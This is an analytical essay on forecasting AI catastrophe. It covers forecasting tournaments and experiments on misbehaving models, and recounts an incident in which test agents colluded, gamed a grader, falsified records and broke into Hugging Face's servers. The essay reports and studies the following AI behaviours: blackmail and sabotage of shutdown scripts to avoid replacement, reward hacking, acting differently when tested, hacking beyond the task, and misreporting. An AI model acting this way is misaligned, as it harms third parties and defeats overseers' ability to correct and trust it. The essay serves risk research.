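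There is good reason to doubt that these results favour the low estimates. The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' opinions, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' opinions. Superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts among themselves, so they may simply have known each other's opinions.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. If the group's median is 0.38%, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% and expects others to agree will score well, while someone who puts it at 10% and makes the same assumption will score badly, even if 10% is right. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring can therefore favour the view already common in the group.

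### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
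| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the real ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single result.

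Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. One reason is that the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

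The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. Their success in forecasting AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about new technology rather than a better understanding of AI.

Individual participants from both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

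The organisers also looked for a link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views about long-range risks, and found correlations close to zero. So far, nobody can claim that the best forecasters are unworried about AI, or that worried forecasters are more accurate. The near-zero correlations are only weak evidence that there is no link, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and luck has a large effect on scores based on 38 questions.

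One reader of the tournament's results notes that some forecasting groups with excellent records, such as Samotsvety and Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admits that the sample is tiny and that people who give higher estimates tend to belong to the same communities.

### The search for events that would change minds

The institute next asked people who disagreed about AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which took place in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and helped to choose the concerned group. The two sides had regular video calls, which addressed one of the main complaints about the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on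 the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

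Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The sides also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Participants suggested about 250 events that might change their minds, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. To measure how informative an event would be, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty would disappear, on average, once they knew whether it had happened. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

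$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the nearer event, the value of learning whether *C* happens is

$$H(P(U))-\big[P(C)\,H(P(U\mid C))+P(\text{not }C)\,H(P(U\mid \text{not }C))\big]$$

In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. Her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so her estimate would fall to 15.7% if the event doesn't happen. Learning whether it happens would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which is similar to the most informative events for the concerned group.

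One of the best questions for bringing sceptical and concerned participants closer together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

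This is partly arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Anyone who is already confident must expect to stay confident, even if some unlikely event would change their mind completely.

The table gives the median answers for some of the events. Participants didn't estimate what the risk would be if an event failed to happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it from the participants' other answers.

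| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters with large and rising death tolls | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
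| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Government requires testing of AI models before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but were willing to respond to demonstrations. If evaluators found that AI had the abilities they were testing for, the sceptics' median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group's median would barely change, to 25%, because its members already thought AI was likely to develop those abilities.

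Each side would also learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. This is sensible if those peers would do so only for good reasons, but it doesn't tell us what those reasons would be. If people on the same side are all waiting for one another, the whole group could be slow to respond to new evidence.

We shouldn't read too much into individual numbers. On a ten-minute version of the question about rising death tolls, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk rose to 37% if the disasters happened. On a more careful version, which took participants about an hour, it fell to 17%. Both answers make sense, since such disasters would show that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting to prevent a catastrophe.

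### Which of the events have happened

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than either group in the tournament expected, reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the later study, the sceptics gave AI a better chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 than the concerned group did. Neither group expected such success to change its view of the risk much, so it would do little to settle their dispute.

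Some events that would have reassured the concerned group have not happened. A six-month pause by developers would have lowered its median to 9%, and a fall in investment would have lowered it to 10%. The group had given these events only a 5% and a 12% chance, and they could still happen before 2030, so we can learn little from their absence. AI has also not caused a series of disasters with rising death tolls, which both sides thought unlikely too.

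A less clear case is AI that can independently write and deploy other AI, which the concerned group gave a 10% chance and the sceptics 2%. By Anthropic's count, 26% of its research and development is done with only broad human oversight. That is a large step towards such AI, but people still set the direction and decide what to release.

The evaluators' finding could also be hard to judge. "Copy itself" might mean that a program starts a new copy whenever someone shuts one down, or it might mean that an AI breaks into secure data centres and runs there. The second would be far harder for a large model and far more alarming. Unless evaluators agree in advance on what counts, each side could interpret the same result in its own favour.

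Some events that sound dramatic wouldn't change forecasters' estimates. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's collection of study data, one sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would keep that estimate even if at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks relied on AI and a security breach killed or injured at least 100 people.

### What accuracy about capabilities can support

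A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do deserves more trust about when powerful AI will arrive, but not necessarily about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Both groups already think there is about a 90% chance that it will arrive by 2100. If a sceptic who puts the total risk of catastrophe at 0.12% became certain of that arrival and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise to only about 0.13%.

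Faster progress could also make a catastrophe more likely once powerful AI arrives, because people would have less time to learn to control it. Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, most of them kept their old estimates. Forecasters can therefore revise their estimates by very different amounts after the same surprise, depending on whether they think the danger comes mainly from fast progress.

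The scenario *AI 2027* shows how much a good record can support a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published it in April 2025. It describes the following years in enough detail for people to grade its predictions, and some have done so. In the story, AI companies automate much of their own research in 2027. In one ending they then race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and people keep control.

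Both endings follow from the same events, so predicting those events correctly doesn't favor either ending (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). A high grade would be good evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand the pace of AI development. Slower progress than they predicted would suggest that the danger is further away, but not that it is smaller.

Even forecasts about timing are shaky. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same researchers didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology, but a 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

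The tournament stopped collecting forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so its forecasts mostly can't show how people responded to it. To follow changes in forecasts more closely, the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel in November 2025 that repeatedly asks experts about AI progress. A panel can show who changed their mind, when, and whether they had said beforehand that they would. This tests reasoning better than a single set of forecasts does, although it still measures accuracy only on questions whose answers are known.

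*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far we should trust the more accurate side's forecasts about 2100 once the study's shorter-term questions have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute expects for most of them by 2030. That should depend on which questions that side gets right. Correctly predicting when AI systems resist control should count for much more than correctly predicting test scores or economic growth, which should count for little because neither group connected them closely with catastrophe.

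Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. In the later study, the sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from how many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

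The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected it in 2045. Many of the sceptics therefore expect a slower loss of control, so results about the speed of change are more relevant to them than their estimates for 2100 suggest.

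### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Researchers can learn more by testing the individual steps that would lead to a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out one possible sequence in which an AI does something dangerous, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, an AI breaking out of a test environment is some evidence about the first step but very little about whether humanity could recover from a disaster.

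We can test parts of a forecast of AI catastrophe without risking the catastrophe. One such part is the chance that people would detect dangerous behaviour in time if it occurred. Testers could secretly plant 100 harmful actions in an AI's work and count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 100, we could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 3% of such actions. But this would hold only for actions like the planted ones, and a more capable AI might find ways of causing harm that the testers hadn't imagined.

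Several imperfect safeguards can provide good protection if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three would fail once in a thousand times. But if one weakness defeats all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. Tests should therefore include attempts to defeat all the safeguards at once.

Governments can decide beforehand which checkpoint results would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two in a report for the research organisation RAND, which language models largely drafted under human direction. The first is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and the second is AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans based on slow progress need revising. Anthropic may already be halfway to the second, depending on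 how one defines automation.

These triggers are about speed, so a government can't use them to judge whether AI is becoming harder to control. For that it would need other triggers, such as monitors catching a smaller share of planted harmful actions, or an AI evading shutdown outside a test. Sarma and colleagues, like Nielsen, also recommend separate forecasts for different policies.

A result is most likely to separate the camps if they give it very different probabilities and it bears on whether people can control AI. The closest example is a finding by evaluators, before 2030, that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%, so it would favour the concerned group's view of near-term AI by 25 to 1 if it happened, but the sceptics' view by only 1.3 to 1 if it didn't.

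Most of these tests can therefore provide little evidence for the sceptics, because the concerned group also thinks the alarming events will probably not happen by 2030. A fairer test would use an alarming event that the concerned group considers very likely by a certain date or level of AI ability. If they gave it a 90% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, the result would favour one side by nine to one. Forecasters who are nearly certain of catastrophe should find it easiest to name such an event, unless they expect catastrophe to come without warning.

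## What tests on today's AI systems say about future catastrophe

Researchers can test existing AI models in situations where a dangerous system would be more likely to misbehave than a safe one. Forecasters and sceptics disagree about how far the results apply to much more powerful systems. How far they apply depends on why a model misbehaved and whether the same cause would be present in a more capable model.

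### The evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) assessed one route to catastrophe, in which an AI whose goals conflict with ours seeks power to achieve them. Hadshar reviewed the literature and interviewed six researchers who work on the risk, none of them sceptics.

The evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions reward instead of what its designers wanted. Besides toy cases like the boat in the game CoastRunners, Hadshar cites a medical screening system from 2019 that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system rated them healthier than they were. In one experiment, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than weaker ones, sometimes very suddenly. But no known case of specification gaming had been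 catastrophic.

Hadshar found the evidence weaker for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Researchers trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and in new mazes it went to the corner instead of the cheese. All the examples she found were demonstrations like this, and nobody could look inside the agent to check whether it had a goal. A system that has learned the wrong goal may also just perform badly, in which case nobody will deploy it.

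The claim that AI systems would seek power had strong theoretical support but weak empirical support. Mathematicians had proved that, under certain assumptions, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. Some language models had produced text about wanting resources or wanting to avoid shutdown, but this may have been imitation of their training text. Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI seeking power in the real world.

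She suggested that the AI of 2023 might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to show these behaviours. That explanation could have been used to excuse any negative result, but it also implied that the evidence should get stronger as AI improved, if the theory was right.

### Experiments on blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals didn't conflict with the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

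The control shows that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour. The 96% rate shows that training had not ruled out blackmail, but it isn't an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately removed the harmless alternatives.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

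Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction came first. When they told the models explicitly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some newer models interfered even when told not to. The dispute shows why this control matters, since clearer instructions would fix resistance caused by a misreading but might not stop a model that resists in order to finish its task.

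In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader criticism, comparing research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of unwanted goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people thought she had invented a word, but she may have been naming two things she saw. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but he found from videotapes that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

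Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are repeating three mistakes of that period: they rely on anecdotes, lack a clear theory of what they are looking for, and too readily describe a model's behaviour in terms of human motives. Their criticism is a good reason to discount striking transcripts that lack a comparison. It applies less to the blackmail study, which had a control condition and counted results over many runs. Whether the blackmailing system had human-like motives would matter little to a victim, but it matters for prediction because the motive determines where else the behaviour would appear.

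### When a system recognises the test

A good result is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have failed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and safe systems pass a test 98% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how often dangerous systems pass too:

| Dangerous systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
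|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 50% | 11% | 86% |
| 80% | 17% | 71% |
| 98% | 20% | 20% |

A dangerous system that can tell it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes dangerous systems more likely to pass, which moves the test down the table. If 80% of them pass, a pass is very weak evidence of safety, although a failure is still alarming. More tests of the same kind don't help much. If 80% of dangerous systems recognise every test, they will pass a hundred tests as easily as one, and the chance that a system that passes them all is dangerous will stay close to 17%.

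In 2025, models already had much of the ability to distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell the two apart from records of each. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

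Lynch and colleagues found signs that a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. In one version of their experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This isn't a controlled comparison, because something else about those runs might explain both the conclusion and the behaviour.

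*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to a causal test of whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained o3 to follow rules against covert misbehaviour, and the rate of such misbehaviour across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned being tested more often. It misbehaved less when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

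Developers can't conclude from a falling rate of misbehaviour in tests that a model is behaving better in general unless they also check whether it is getting better at spotting tests. A model that behaves better when it spots a test isn't necessarily dangerous, just as most people who drive more carefully when they see a police car aren't dangerous drivers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had designed the test to find out whether they would. Gowers had begun writing about extinction before reading about the incident in detail, and mentions its "more disturbing aspects".

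OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

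The most detailed account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research. Some of the ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave messages for other agents in a software store they all used. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat.

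Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers, but the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would also check how they got them. They spent days trying to get past this supposed check. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

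This differs from OpenAI's first announcement (2026) that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The difference matters because an agent that learns how to fool the grader can make every later result worthless, which is worse than cheating on one task by stealing its answer.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published before it knew whose AI was responsible.

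METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board took part. Some ruined their own chances of completing a task to gather information for the others. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, although the falsifications investigators found were small and obvious experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated grader.

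The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They say the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The overall numbers are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents were thinking, which are also open to the over-interpretation that Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

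The attack is weak evidence that AI is more capable than people thought. Barry (2026) says in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that Epoch AI already expected models to be able to do this, based on expert assessments and tests. The SANS Internet Storm Center likewise argues in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the speed and autonomy were new but the methods were not.

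The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence about what models will do without being asked. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join in. This suggests that the agents turned to cheating and hacking when honest work failed, not that they had wanted to attack Hugging Face from the start.

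OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during training of the models involved. In one exercise, an agent broke into the place where the answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official channel, and thinks they generalised this to unapproved channels.

The incident strengthens all three parts of Hadshar's case. It is specification gaming on a scale that harmed another company. The unapproved cooperation looks like goal misgeneralization outside a demonstration, though nobody can yet say whether cooperating was a goal for the agents or just a habit. The agents also sought a modest kind of power when they took over accounts and machines to improve their scores. Her explanation for the weak evidence of 2023 has held up well, because the evidence got stronger as models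 became more capable and persistent.

The incident provides much less support for the claim that AI will try to take over the world. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR didn't investigate whether they would have done anything worse. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products.

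That is a useful control, but "outlier" is too generous a word, because OpenAI's own timeline shows agents running into impossible tasks and leaving each other messages from May onwards. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for systems that companies run in large numbers. If half of all agents would misbehave in some situation, cutting that to 0.5% would still leave 100 misbehaving out of every 20,000.

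### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares see real misbehaviour as a sign of the strange drives they expect AI training to produce. Barnett and colleagues quote the pair's six kinds of evidence:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
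- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update made ChatGPT flatter its users.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and that all of it is human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate. They argue that if AI has human-like drives, anyone willing to create superintelligent people, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be, should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people.

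Humanlike writing is weaker evidence of humanlike motives than it seems. Language models learn to write from human text, so a model with a strange drive would probably still describe it in human terms. When the agents in the Hugging Face incident found the message board, one wrote "OH MY GOD!", as a person might, but we can infer little from it about what caused the agent to join in.

Experiments could better distinguish the two theories. If the drives come from human text, removing stories of blackmail and betrayal from a model's training data should reduce that behaviour, and what remains should follow recognisable motives such as fear or loyalty. If training produces alien drives, changing the training text should make little difference, and researchers should find models that go to great lengths, in many unrelated situations, for something no person would want.

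So far the evidence doesn't fit either theory neatly. People also cheat and are loyal to their peers, but students cheat to improve their own grades, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrecked their own runs so that others might score better on a test. Since this kind of behaviour increased while training was rewarding cheating, the rewards seem to be an important part of the explanation. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers don't get the AI they intend. But it counts against their claim that the result is practically impossible to predict, because it is not very surprising that an AI rewarded for cheating learns to cheat.

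Whether misbehaviour is rare depends on what we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. But nearly all the agents that had been on the board for several hours when the attack began took part in it. Everyday conversations may be harmless, but they rarely involve an impossible task, plenty of time and encouragement from others.

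Barnett and colleagues also say that bizarre behaviour under hostile prompts is weak evidence about superintelligence, because there is no reason to expect people to choose its inputs to make it fail. But broken test questions were enough to prompt the agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody was trying to make those agents fail.

Another weakness of the argument about superintelligent people is that it works only if the AI shares human morality as well as human vices. Several of the six examples are among the worst things people do, and a superintelligence with a dictator's motives would be human-like in the relevant sense and still extremely dangerous.

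### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares think that correcting every fault developers find in today's models won't be enough. In their view, people can test an AI, make mistakes and try again only until it is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Once it is that powerful, it must never try to kill us, because it would succeed. Developers' methods therefore have to work the first time on a system more powerful than any they could test them on.

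Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between AI that people can control and AI that they can't. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to just switch off, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can learn from its failures. They argue that if parents used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, there would likewise be many chances to notice problems before the enhanced people could overpower everyone else.

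A gradual transition would give people valuable practice, but it would still include a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody can practise on that one. Suppose developers' methods have worked on ten generations of AI. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that they fail on the next. That assumes the next generation is like the previous ten, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to differ in the most important way, because it could defeat humanity if it tried.

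Practice also helps only if people notice failures and fix their causes. The months before the Hugging Face attack are a test of how well one leading company did this, and OpenAI's report includes the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team sees disallowed access and messages |
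| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using a message board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the software store; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and block the routes they used |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in |

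The warnings that Barnett and colleagues rely on came more than six weeks before the attack. Staff responded in July by closing the specific routes that agents had used, but the agents remained just as inclined to look for others. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered.

*AI 185 preference cascade*, a newsletter from September 2026, reports what may have been another warning, an earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI had decided not to disclose. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer used to think catastrophe unlikely, partly because they expected society to react to the danger. The writer now has much less faith that it would, and suspects that nobody outside OpenAI would have heard about the incident if Hugging Face hadn't gone public.

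That suspicion is hard to check, but OpenAI later gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. It also shut down the research model and announced stricter isolation, more monitoring and changes to its training. The incident shows that people can correct a serious failure while AI is still weak enough to stop, but that they may not do so until someone has been harmed, which would be too late with a system that could defeat attempts to stop it.

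The next few generations of AI can provide better evidence. If methods developed on one model keep working on its more capable successors, including in situations that the successors don't recognise as tests, that would support Barnett and colleagues' view. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning would deserve more weight if each new generation misbehaves in new ways and developers have to start again, or if the methods improve behaviour only in tests that the models recognise.

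## What would count as evidence of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. How close today's systems are to it partly determines how many more chances people will get to practise on weak AI. Some researchers argued early in 2026 that AI already had general intelligence, but others think the tests behind such claims measure something narrower.

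The claim that a machine could have general intelligence isn't extraordinary. Human brains are physical systems and have it, so anyone who thinks a computer never could needs to explain why. The claim that a particular machine has it now is bolder, because earlier machines that did something impressive, such as playing chess, usually could do little else. But ordinary evidence could still establish it. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 100 needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. If the machine passed two independent tests, and general systems were ten times as likely as narrow ones to pass each, that would be enough. It is hard to find such tests and to agree on what they should measure.

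### What different standards would accept

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Machines took about 75 years to reach that level. In a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it what sort of person to imitate, and 36% when they hadn't. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled judges 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable model. Success in a five-minute chat therefore depends a good deal on style.

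François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge and practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, given what the learner already knows. Someone who plays a new game well after ten rounds is more intelligent, in this sense, than a program that needs ten million. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, uses a similar standard in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

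Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in 2023. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. They then placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI, "emerging", which means roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The scale lets people discuss progress without arguing about where a threshold lies, but the researchers did not settle which tasks a general system must be able to do.

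In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues, including Bengio and Marcus, proposed defining AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, reading and writing, memory and visual processing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

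Scoring a system on ten separate abilities shows what it lacks, but the total can mislead. A system with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget each day's work by the next. Psychologists derived the ten abilities from how people's test scores vary together. Nobody has shown that an AI's abilities fall into the same groups, so we may learn much less about an AI than about a person from the same subtest.

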